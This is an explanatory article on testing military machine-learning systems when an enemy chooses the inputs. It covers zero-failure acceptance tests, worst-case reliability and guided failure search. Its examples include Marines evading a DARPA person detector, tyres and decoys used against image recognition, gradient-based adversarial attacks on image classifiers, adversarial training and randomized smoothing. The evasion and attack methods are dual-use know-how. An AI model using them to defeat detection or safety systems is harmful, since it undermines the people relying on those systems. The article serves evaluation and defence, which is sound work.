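# Reliability tests of military AI when an enemy chooses the inputs

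## What a test on sampled inputs shows, and what an enemy changes

Reliability testing measures how often a system does its job. Before a radar, missile seeker or surveillance camera enters service, the armed forces buying it use this kind of testing in an acceptance test, which decides whether they take the system. Some of these systems now contain machine learning, which means that engineers fitted a mathematical model to thousands of labelled examples instead of writing rules for, say, telling a tank from a lorry. Inspecting such a model usually does not reveal how it will classify a new image, so buyers rely heavily on tests.

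The usual reliability test is a sampled test. Testers draw inputs from the conditions they expect in use, run the system on them and count the failures, without searching for inputs that would make it fail. From the count they derive a statement such as "at least 99 per cent reliable at 95 per cent confidence". That statement holds when inputs arise without regard to the system, but an enemy looks for the disguise, dummy or false signal that defeats this particular system, and then uses it.

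### The operational profile and the zero-failure rule

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, sets out the theory of reliability testing for ordinary software. The input space is the set of everything the system could ever receive, and the system gives a wrong result on some of those inputs. The operational profile is a probability distribution that gives each input's chance of turning up in use. For a camera at the gate of a base, a delivery van in daylight has a high probability and a tractor in a snowstorm has a low one. The tester doesn't know which inputs cause failures or which inputs will arrive, so reliability is defined as the probability that the system handles the next input correctly.

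To estimate that chance, testers draw inputs with the probabilities of the profile and compare each result with the right answer. The simplest acceptance rule allows no failures at all. Suppose the buyer wants reliability $R$, and suppose the system is in truth no better than that. It then gets one trial right with probability at most $R$, and it gets $n$ independent trials right with probability at most $R^n$. The buyer picks $n$ large enough to make this lucky run rare, no likelier than $1-C$, where $C$ is the confidence he asks for:

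$$R^n \le 1-C, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

For 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, $\ln 0.05$ is −2.9957 and $\ln 0.99$ is −0.01005. The quotient is 298.07, so the test needs 299 trials without a failure. With 298 trials, a system that is exactly 99 per cent reliable would still have a 5.004 per cent chance of passing them all, just above the 5 per cent allowed.

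| Required reliability | Failure-free trials at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 29 |
| 95 per cent | 59 |
| 99 per cent | 299 |
| 99.9 per cent | 2,995 |
| 99.99 per cent | 29,956 |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, requires about ten times as many trials. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car maker who can tolerate one crash in 100 million miles and would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that the car is that safe. The 299-trial test also rejects many good systems. A system that is exactly 99 per cent reliable passes only one time in twenty, and a system that passes nineteen times in twenty can fail on no more than about one in 5,800 inputs.

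A confidence of 95 per cent means that a system below the required reliability has at most a 5 per cent probability of passing the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024), which applies the same formula to software that estimates the age of shoppers at a till, describes confidence as a lower bound on the probability that the reliability statement is correct. That is not strictly right, because confidence is a property of the test procedure. If a manufacturer submitted only bad systems, every system that passed would be bad, and the 95 per cent figure would still be correct. To work out the probability that a particular system is reliable enough, a buyer has to add an assumption about how good such systems tend to be before they are tested. Even then, on assumptions that Strigini and Littlewood call quite reasonable, a system that has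 run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running as long again without one.

If a system fails during testing, someone will want to repair it and continue. For safety-critical software, Littlewood and Wright treat the test as a set number of cases that must run without failure, and they study how many cases to require after a failure and repair. Strigini and Littlewood report that some nuclear regulators treat any changed program as a new one and restart its evaluation from nothing. This approach seems appropriate for learned systems, because retraining on a few new examples can change a model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the repair.

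### The assumptions behind the number

Trials must be independent. Successive readings from one sensor resemble each other, so Strigini and Littlewood advise counting a series of correlated readings as a single input. By that rule, a seeker that takes several hundred images during one approach to one target has gone through only one trial.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues also worry that the formula gives every trial the same probability of failure, while real classifiers find some inputs much harder than others. They therefore call their use of it a rule of thumb. The worry is justified for a test set assembled by hand, but it weakens if testers draw inputs at random from the profile, because every draw then has the same chance of landing on a hard input.

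The most important assumption is that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the inputs in the test. Strigini and Littlewood write that the accuracy of the estimate depends "crucially" on how alike the two environments are, and that errors in the profile can in theory put the estimate anywhere between 0 and 1. Some specialists thought that the errors likely in practice do little harm, but Strigini and Littlewood answered that there was too little experience for a tester to know in advance which approximations are safe. A background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) adds that whoever samples a population must first describe it, including its rare and exceptional cases. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes profile-based testing of learned components as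 "in its infancy" and counts two earlier studies that explicitly considered the profile.

### Average-case and worst-case reliability

Write $D$ for the operational profile and $f(x)$ for the probability that the system fails on input $x$. For a program that always gives the same answer to the same input, $f(x)$ is 0 or 1. For a sensor in the open, where light, wind and noise vary from one moment to the next, it can lie anywhere between. Average-case reliability is the probability of a correct result on an input drawn from the profile:

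$$R_{\text{avg}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[f(x)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs, each weighted by its probability in the profile. The zero-failure rule applies only to this average.

Now let an attacker interfere. Write $A(x)$ for the set of inputs into which he can turn $x$, with $x$ itself among them, since he can also leave things alone. Worst-case reliability is the probability of a correct result when he picks the most damaging member of that set each time:

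$$R_{\text{worst}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} f(x')\Big]$$

If he can choose the input outright from some set $A$, the average drops out and the formula shrinks to $1-\max_{x\in A} f(x)$.

Worst-case reliability can never exceed average-case reliability. Beyond that, the one figure puts no limit on the other. Take a classifier that fails on one input in 1,000, so that its average-case reliability is 99.9 per cent. If all its failing inputs lie where no attacker can bring about the conditions, the worst-case figure is 99.9 per cent too. If every ordinary input has a failing one within the attacker's reach, the worst-case figure is zero. A sampled test gives the same results in both cases, because the testers learn the value of $f$ only at the points they happen to draw. (For image classifiers, researchers can estimate how far the nearest failing input lies from an ordinary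 one, though for models of practical size they cannot usually compute the distance exactly.)

The worst case therefore depends on what $A(x)$ contains. If the attacker has no limits, the worst case is trivial, because he can simply cover the camera. A threat model sets limits by stating what the attacker knows, what he can change and what resources he has. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the American standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside, though he may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. One might know the model's design but not its trained parameters, for example. White-box attacks rest on very strong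 assumptions, and Vassilev and colleagues defend studying them mainly as a way to test a system against the worst adversary.

Access is separate from knowledge. An army that captures a working sensor can put as many test objects in front of it as it likes, even without understanding the software. If it can only watch which of its vehicles get hit, it learns slowly and with heavy losses. Money is a crude measure of what an attacker puts into an attack. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* takes up a suggestion to model break-ins by the attacker's effort, including his education, skill and experience.

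The enemy's methods have standard names. Evasion is altering an input at the time of use so that the system misreads it, as a crew might do by draping its vehicle. A decoy is an object built to look like a target to the system. Jamming drowns out a signal so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Poisoning is tampering with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, in one variety only when a chosen trigger is present. Poisoning changes $f$, the system itself, before the acceptance test begins, while the other four methods change what reaches the system in the field.

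### What search does

Suppose the earlier system, which fails on one input in 1,000, always fails on the same inputs. It has a 74 per cent chance of passing the 299-trial test without a failure, and the buyer has no cause for complaint, since the system is 99.9 per cent reliable and he asked for 99 per cent.

An attacker who can try candidates at random from the same distribution will on average need 1,000 tries to hit a failure. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one he needs

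$$1-0.999^n \ge 0.95, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge 2{,}995$$

This is the zero-failure rule with $R$ at 0.999. The documentation of *reliability*, a software package for such calculations, gives the same 2,995 as the number of items an inspector must test to show 99.9 per cent reliability. The tester and the attacker both sample at random from the same inputs, so the same number of draws gives each of them the same chance of finding a failure.

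The tester and the attacker then use the failure differently. The tester records one failure in about 3,000 trials, which is a good score, while the attacker keeps the input to use again. Strigini and Littlewood point out that a program which has failed once on a given input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Uesato and colleagues state in a proposition that the attacker's best plan is to find the input with the highest probability of failure and present it repeatedly. From then on, the system's reliability against him is $1-f(x)$ at that one input, which is zero for this system, even though its average-case reliability is still 99.9 per cent.

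The calculation is less simple in the field, where an enemy cannot reproduce an input exactly because distance, angle and light change. He needs a disguise that works across a range of these conditions, and such a disguise may be much rarer than a single failing image. The number of tries he can make also depends on what he can test against. At a thousandth of a second each, 2,995 tries against a copy of the software take three seconds, but most armies could not make that many live tries against a weapon in action. Which calculation is relevant depends on the threat model.

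Guided search finds failures faster than random trial. Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind measured the difference on two simulated tasks. In the first, a trained agent steered a car round randomly generated tracks and failed if it touched a wall. In the second, a trained agent kept a jointed human figure on its feet and failed if the figure fell. The random search drew starting conditions, a track or a posture, until the agent failed. For the guided search, the researchers first trained a second model to estimate how dangerous each starting condition was. They trained it on records from the agent's training, when earlier versions had crashed or fallen far more often. The guided search then drew a batch of conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest estimate, and repeated this until the agent failed.

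Across five trained agents for each task, the guided search cut the median number of runs needed to find a failure from 1,000 to 5 for the driver, and from 110,000 to 33 for the standing figure. Computing time for the standing figure fell from 77 hours to about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the guiding model. A cruder method, which replayed the starting conditions that had led to falls in training, cut the median for the standing figure to 10,000 runs. A tester sampling at random would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the standing figure fall at least once, which is more runs than its makers used to train it.

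These experiments are old and were run in simulators, so the size of the saving should not be assumed to hold for weapons. The searcher had the agent's training records, which an enemy would have to steal or reconstruct. But the searcher could use only starting conditions that the usual distribution might have produced, while a real attacker may build inputs that no profile contains.

A tester can also use guided search to estimate average-case reliability. Uesato and colleagues sampled dangerous starting conditions more often than they occur in the profile, then gave those results less weight to keep the estimate unbiased. For the standing figure, this cut the runs needed for a usable estimate from 510,000 to 15,000, but the estimate was still of average-case reliability. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* calls hunting for failures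 and assessing reliability "two distinct types of testing". A long list of failures found by search does not by itself give a failure rate.

### Ordinary mismatch and an enemy who reacts

Test conditions never match the field exactly, and engineers knew this long before anyone worried about attacks on learned models. Strigini and Littlewood describe users finding unforeseen uses for new functions, and new features changing how often people use the old ones. The arithmetic suggests that an enemy who chooses the inputs is a different kind of problem, rather than a severe case of the same mismatch.

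If no input is more than $k$ times as frequent in the field as in the test profile, the failure rate in the field is at most $k$ times the rate in the test. For example, suppose a system fails on 1 per cent of test inputs, and snow is three times as common in the field as the planners assumed. If nothing else is more than three times as common, the failure rate in the field is at most 3 per cent, so the test still gives a useful limit. But if an enemy presents an input at every encounter that the profile expects once in a million, $k$ is a million and the bound is worthless.

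The enemy also chooses an input because the system fails on it. In ordinary mismatch, such as a change in the weather, the field distribution differs from $D$ for reasons unrelated to $f$. Under attack, it depends on $f$ and is concentrated where $f$ is large. This undermines a main advantage of sampled testing, which is that it tends to find the largest faults first. Strigini and Littlewood recommend sampling partly for this reason, measuring a fault's size by the probability that the profile selects an input that triggers it. In a telephone system they cite, 20 per cent of the faults caused 95 per cent of the failures, so repairing a small share of the faults was enough to prevent most failures. The faults that remain after such testing are rarely triggered under $D$, but an enemy who finds one can trigger it as often as he likes.

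The usual remedy for a wrong operational profile fails for the same reason. Strigini and Littlewood advise collecting data from operation and, where possible, recalculating the reliability from them. This works if operating conditions stay the same in the meantime. But data from a war record what the enemy did before the owner repaired the system. The repair gives the enemy a reason to search for weaknesses again, and the next distribution of inputs depends on the weaknesses of the repaired version.

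*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) draws an analogy between a breach and a failure to seek a measure of security that works like a measure of reliability. Such a measure would express how far one can expect a system to stay free of breaches under particular operating conditions, including attack. The paper describes the work as "somewhat tentative" and leaves important questions open. The obvious way to include the enemy in a weapon's profile is to weight average-case and worst-case reliability by the share of encounters in which he interferes. A buyer can easily write that formula, but the enemy decides the share, and he will presumably interfere more often the better his disguise works.

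## Eight Marines who evaded a person detector

In the late 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Squad X, which gave infantry squads robots and sensors to warn them of nearby enemies. The programme included a detector meant to pick out people in city streets. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes how a few Marines evaded it, a story he heard from Phil Root, the army officer who managed Squad X.

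For six days a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to give it training data. On the seventh day Root turned the test into a game. The sensor stood in the middle of a roundabout, and any Marine who touched it undetected would win. Eight Marines tried, and according to Root "not a single one got detected". Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* and HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* relay the book's account of what five of the eight did. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked towards the sensor.

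This account is a participant's recollection, not a published test report. Root ran the programme and had little reason to invent a failure of his own system, but a game in which the detector caught all eight Marines would probably not have made it into a book. Neither *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) nor *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019), in which DARPA publicised the Squad X field tests, mentions the game. Root also gives no control figure for how often the detector caught people walking normally that day, and a broken detector would have produced the same score.

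### What the Marines took away

Scharre attributes the evasions to distributional shift, in which a model trained on one kind of data is applied to another. A typical person detector scores regions of an image and reports a person wherever the score passes a threshold. Training adjusts the model until the people in the examples score high and the rest of the scene scores low. If everyone in the examples is walking upright, the model can succeed by relying on whatever separates an upright walker from a street, such as a head above shoulders or a pair of moving legs, and nothing in the training pushes it to recognise people in any other way.

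Root does not describe which features this detector used, but the Marines' methods fit the explanation. A somersaulting Marine is in full view, but he does not have the upright outline or gait of a person walking. The box hides nearly everything. The Marine with the fir tree kept walking, which suggests that movement alone was not enough to trigger the detector. A human sentry would have stopped all five, because he would know, for example, that a tree should not be moving across the ground. An alarm triggered by any movement would have caught them too, but it would also have gone off for dogs and windblown plastic bags.

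The Marines had no access to the model's software, and they did not need the computation that goes into the printed patches researchers use against image classifiers. But they knew a good deal about the training data because they had spent six days producing it, which puts them somewhere in the grey-box range. An enemy would not get to produce the training data, but could easily guess that a person detector has learned mostly from people on their feet.

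The policy report *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) warns that performance outside the training data "degrades unpredictably and without warning". The lack of warning matters most to the squad relying on the sensor, because their screen is empty whether nobody is coming or two men are approaching under a box.

### Why bad luck is a poor explanation

Suppose the detector had a 95 per cent chance of catching each approach. (The figure is an assumption, since Root gives none.) If the eight approaches were independent, the probability of missing all of them would be

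$$0.05^8 \approx 3.9\times 10^{-11}$$

or about one in 26 billion. Even a detector that caught only half of all approaches would miss eight in a row just once in 256 games.

The approaches were not really independent, though. The detector could only catch or miss the two Marines under the box together, and the two who somersaulted may have gone as a pair too. Counting each pair as one trial leaves at most six trials, and the probability of missing all of them rises to one in 64 million. If a single cause, such as glare or a badly aimed camera, explains all eight misses, then the whole game was one trial, which a 95 per cent detector fails one time in twenty. Without a control, the calculation cannot rule out such a common cause.

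The eight Marines' results were also not independent, because all of them were trying to avoid looking like the people in the training data. The 95 per cent figure describes ordinary walkers, so it did not apply to any of them. The detector could have caught 95 per cent of walkers and no somersaulters. The game is therefore weak evidence about the detector's average-case reliability, which may have been excellent.

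How much does the game reveal about detection of improvised disguises? The zero-failure rule also works in reverse. If $d$ is the average chance of catching such a disguise, then $n$ independent misses are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any value up to

$$d \le 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The upper limit on the detection rate is 31 per cent for eight misses and 53 per cent for four. Eight evasions in eight attempts therefore show that the detector was probably poor at detecting this squad, but they do not prove that it was helpless against disguises.

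The detector is also old. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result does not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is an even weaker guide to current systems. In the 2019 Squad X tests that DARPA describes, the robots combined cameras with ground radar and electronic surveillance, some of it simulated. A cardboard box is much less useful against a radar that registers movement. DARPA published no detection rates for these tests, but fooling two different sensors at once is harder than fooling one.

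### Tyres on bombers

A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base with tyres laid across its wings and the top of its fuselage. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were more likely a disguise, though some observers thought they were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, whose seekers compare infrared images taken near the end of the flight with stored images of the target. A change in the target's appearance might affect such a seeker, which is immune to radio jamming.

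The American evidence comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. According to the transcript of CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, a panel discussion held in September 2024, she said that if a plane pictured from above has tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane", and called this a classic unclassified example.

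The War Zone went further than Moore did when it took her remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose. She named no country in that passage, and she was talking about models that analyse overhead images, not about missile seekers. A seeker that matches images against a stored library need not use machine learning. She gave no test results, and The War Zone reports no missile that missed because of tyres. Her remark is still useful evidence of a weakness in computer vision, because her office was trying out such models and she treated the problem as common knowledge.

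The crews at Engels had little feedback compared with the Marines. They could not test the tyres against a Ukrainian missile, so they had to lay them out and wait to see which aircraft were hit.

### Decoys on the ground

A disguise makes a detector miss a real target, while a decoy makes it report a false one. Engels had both, since someone had painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac next to a real Tu-95 covered in tyres. Lowering the detector's threshold helps it accept a bomber with a broken outline, but it will probably accept more painted bombers too. A buyer who asks only for a detection rate therefore won't learn how often decoys fool the detector.

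The most detailed counts come from the 1999 Kosovo war, in which humans did most of the recognising. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days and aimed part of the campaign at the Yugoslav army in Kosovo. Phil Haun flew 28 missions there in an A-10 attack aircraft, searching for targets by eye and with binoculars. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) recalls that decoys multiplied as the war went on and that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days. Kosovo illustrates how an enemy responds to being watched and how hard it is to count the results even after the war, but it gives no error rate for a learned detector.

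*Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, compares three sets of figures for Yugoslav losses:

| Origin of the figures | Tanks and self-propelled artillery | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon briefing, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The figures measure different things. The Pentagon did not specify on its slide whether its figure meant vehicles destroyed, damaged or merely attacked. NATO counted "successful strikes", in which an aircraft had delivered a weapon on what appeared to be a valid target and at least two sources supported the report. *Newsweek* drew on the work of a team that had visited the sites and found few pieces of destroyed equipment.

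NATO investigated 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, lists 26 wrecks confirmed on site, 67 strikes supported by several sources, 19 duplicate reports, 60 strikes that nobody could confirm and nine decoys, or 5 per cent of the reports. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 38 per cent, although nothing suggests that they did. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* claims that those 60 were probably successful strikes on tanks.

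*Nine Myths About Kosovo* (2000), in the same magazine, dismisses the issue, reporting that NATO airmen hit just 25 decoys across all types of vehicle, against 974 validated hits. The magazine belongs to an association that promotes air power, but the numbers come from NATO's own survey and count against any claim that pilots mostly bombed dummies. The figure of 25 is less reliable as an upper limit on the number of decoys hit, because it includes only those the investigators recognised. NATO's definition of a validated hit required a target that *appeared* valid, and the two sources could both be views from the air, such as a pilot's report and the video from his cockpit. A decoy good enough to fool the pilot might well fool someone watching the video.

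Decoys also do not explain most of the gap between NATO's claims and the wrecks found. *Disjointed War* attributes the poor results of the strikes mainly to cloud, rough terrain, strict rules of engagement and slow targeting. NATO argued that the Yugoslavs had removed damaged vehicles, and Castle reports that NATO's evidence included tracks left by tanks being dragged away. The inspection team that *Newsweek* relied on found no drag marks. Yugoslavia's own arms-control declarations list 1,025 tanks before the war and 1,016 after it, though the RAND study treats the second declaration with caution.

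Haun returned in 2010 to six of the places he had attacked. Witnesses confirmed his report wherever he had identified a vehicle by sight. The exception was a large barn, which he had judged to contain armour because heavy equipment had left tracks leading to it from freshly dug earthworks. Those cues usually went with tanks. He does not describe the barn as a decoy, but a decoy exploits the same kind of inference. Unexploded bombs kept him from checking the areas where the Serbs had placed many of their decoys.

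The published evidence is thinner for Ukraine. The War Zone reported in 2024 that both sides used physical decoys and that Ukraine had used more of them, but it did not say how many weapons were fired at them. It also quoted David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, who thought an inflatable F-35 would no longer fool anyone and that a decoy now has to reproduce the real aircraft's signature and the pattern of activity around it. If he is right, better recognition makes decoys more expensive, so an air force can afford fewer of them.

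### Retraining on boxes and trees

The obvious fix is to photograph people under boxes, behind fir trees and in mid-somersault, add the pictures to the training data and retrain the detector. It would probably then catch those disguises. Retraining may also help against other disguises, since a model trained on people in many positions and coverings is less likely to rely on an upright outline. It also pushes the enemy towards disguises that take more effort or slow them down, as somersaulting for 300 metres already does.

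But the repair is only known to work for the disguises in the new data. To check it against others, testers would have to leave some types of disguise out of the retraining and measure detection on those types. A better test would give a new squad a few days to invent its own disguises, and would also count false alarms on ordinary traffic. The accounts of Root's game include no second round against a retrained detector.

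Moore doubted that the repair would last. In her example, CSIS records, it takes six months to adapt a model to tyres, the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day, and the new covering "breaks the models right again". She offered this as an illustration and cited no test. It describes a countermeasure cycle, in which an enemy defeats a system, its owner repairs it and the enemy defeats it again. Suppose that each repair works completely but takes $r$ days, and that the enemy then needs $e$ days to find a covering that defeats it completely. The share of time during which the system works is

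$$\frac{e}{e+r}$$

With Moore's numbers, one day for the enemy to find a disguise and about 180 days to retrain the model, the system works roughly half of one per cent of the time. Her host, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague who studies AI in the Ukraine war and says that models there have to change every week because Russian tactics do. If both sides need a week, the system works half the time. These figures are crude, since real disguises and repairs only partly work, but they show why Moore cared so much about the speed of retraining.

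Her command planned to try a faster method in October 2024. Five companies would each provide a computer-vision model that soldiers could retrain without writing code, and the companies would have no contact with the users during the trial. Moore called the idea that users could do this work a hypothesis. The users were to grade the models mainly on ease of use, so even a good result would not show how well a retrained model handles a covering that was not in its training data.

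## Image classifiers under computed attack

Root gave no figure for how often his detector detected people who were not hiding. Researchers can measure both the average-case and worst-case reliability of a single image classifier on the same pictures, because they have the software and can attack it as often as they like. Many use CIFAR-10, a public set of colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, ships and frogs. Each photograph is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers.

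### How an attacker uses the gradient

Engineers train a network by reducing its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They calculate how the loss would change if they adjusted each of the network's parameters slightly, then move every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and instead calculates how a slight change to each of the 3,072 numbers in the picture would affect the loss. These rates of change form the gradient, written $\nabla_x L(x,y)$ for a picture $x$ whose correct class is $y$.

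The threat model allows him to change each number by at most $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice. The simplest attack moves every number by the full amount in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Each change is tiny, but all of them raise the loss. If the loss is roughly linear near $x$ and every slope has the same size $g$, the 3072 changes together raise the loss by $3072\,\varepsilon g$. If the attacker picked the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the loss would typically change by $\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon g$, or about $55\,\varepsilon g$. Using the gradient to pick the directions is therefore about 55 times as effective as adding random noise of the same size.

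The loss curves, so a stronger attack takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ means that the attacker moves any number that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the nearest value within that limit. The attack is called projected gradient descent.

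### Two figures for one network

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked all 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. Their standard network classified 95.2 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly, but only 32.7 per cent after the one-step attack and 3.5 per cent after a 20-step attack. The share of pictures a network classifies correctly under attack is called robust accuracy. It estimates worst-case reliability within the limit $\varepsilon$, but it can be too high because an attack may miss a harmful change that exists.

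Mądry and colleagues then hardened a network by adversarial training, in which engineers attack each picture during training and have the network learn from the altered version. The hardened network correctly classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered pictures and 45.8 per cent of pictures altered by the 20-step attack.

RobustBench, a public ranking, tests its entries with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. On 2 April 2026 its top CIFAR-10 entry was a 2024 network whose training data included 300 million synthetic pictures. It scored 93.68 per cent on unaltered pictures and 73.71 per cent under attack. The ranking also includes a standard network, which scored 94.78 per cent on unaltered pictures and 0.0 per cent under attack. A buyer who tested the two networks only on a sample of unaltered pictures would find them almost equal and might prefer the standard one.

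Robust networks still make more errors on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary networks do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the two, using the robust networks listed on RobustBench. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 99.5 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, while the ten most robust average 93.65 per cent, about thirteen times as many errors. Some of this gap comes from the designs that robustness researchers choose. Across the whole list, robust networks average 12.0 points below the best ordinary network and 7.6 points below an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The list's 98 networks date from 2018 to 2024, so it may lag behind current research.

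Accuracy is lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading entry on RobustBench scores 75.22 per cent on unaltered pictures and 42.66 per cent under attack. Even the scores under attack may be too high. Bunzel ranks a different CIFAR-10 network first, at 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but it ranks second on RobustBench because another attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10 per cent. Other defences have lost far more than two points when tested against a new attack.

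### Why failures lie so close

A network that correctly classifies 99 out of 100 noisy copies of a picture still has only a tiny margin. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Take a correctly classified picture made up of $n$ numbers, each between 0 and 1, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number. Suppose the network gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat.

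Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across. That part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the size of the picture. If the boundary lies at distance $d$, the noise crosses it with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to $\mu$ gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

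For $\mu = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.326 and the nearest failure lies at a distance of 0.23. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, since each of its $n$ components adds $\sigma^2$ on average to the squared length. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a typical noisy copy lies 38.8 from the original, about 167 times as far as the nearest failure. Spread evenly over the picture, the harmful change would move each number by about a sixth of a step on the 255-step brightness scale, while the noise typically moves each number by about 25 steps.

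Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the nearest failures that gradient search found. For most test pictures, the distance to the nearest failure was close to the prediction, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In one example, a network mistook a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1 per cent of noisy copies. The formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But when any wrong class counted as a failure, the search found one at 0.024, so the formula can make a network look much safer than it is.

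Changing the shape of the boundary does not remove the problem. A theorem on Gaussian distributions shows that for any classifier with an error rate $\mu$ below one half in such noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of a failure. Average-case reliability limits worst-case reliability here because the inputs follow a known distribution that spreads over a great many dimensions, but it sets no such limit in general. Ford and colleagues also cite 2018 work by Gilmer and others that proves similar limits from the error rate on ordinary inputs. These proofs mostly cover simple artificial distributions, and nobody has shown that photographs of tanks follow such a distribution.

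Testing for a wider margin is hard with this kind of noise. For a flat boundary to be at a distance of 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.1$, the error rate in noise would have to fall to $\Phi(-5)$, or about one in 3.5 million. To show this at 95 per cent confidence under the zero-failure rule, a tester would need to run over ten million noisy copies of a single picture without a failure.

### A guarantee that comes from sampling

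Sampling can nevertheless give a guarantee against an attacker if the system itself adds the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier around an existing one. When a picture arrives, the system makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading answer, and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change to the picture shorter than

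$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. A proof of this kind for a given input is called a robustness certificate.

The proof uses the geometry of the flat boundary again. An attacker who changes the picture moves the centre of the noise cloud, but he cannot choose the noise, because the owner draws it afterwards. Cohen and colleagues show that, among the underlying classifiers that give the observed probabilities, the one most affected by such a move has a flat boundary at right angles to it. With two classes, a move of length $\ell$ therefore leaves the leading answer with a probability of at least $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\ell/\sigma\big)$. This bound stays above one half while $\ell$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which equals $R$ when $p_B = 1-p_A$.

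The owner cannot calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, but he can estimate it with the same arithmetic that a buyer uses in an acceptance test. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network calls all of 299 noisy copies a tank. (The owner must have settled on "tank" as the candidate answer beforehand, perhaps from a few separate copies.) By the zero-failure rule, $p_A$ is at least 0.99 at 95 per cent confidence, so $p_B$ is at most 0.01, and

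$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(2.326 + 2.326) = 1.16$$

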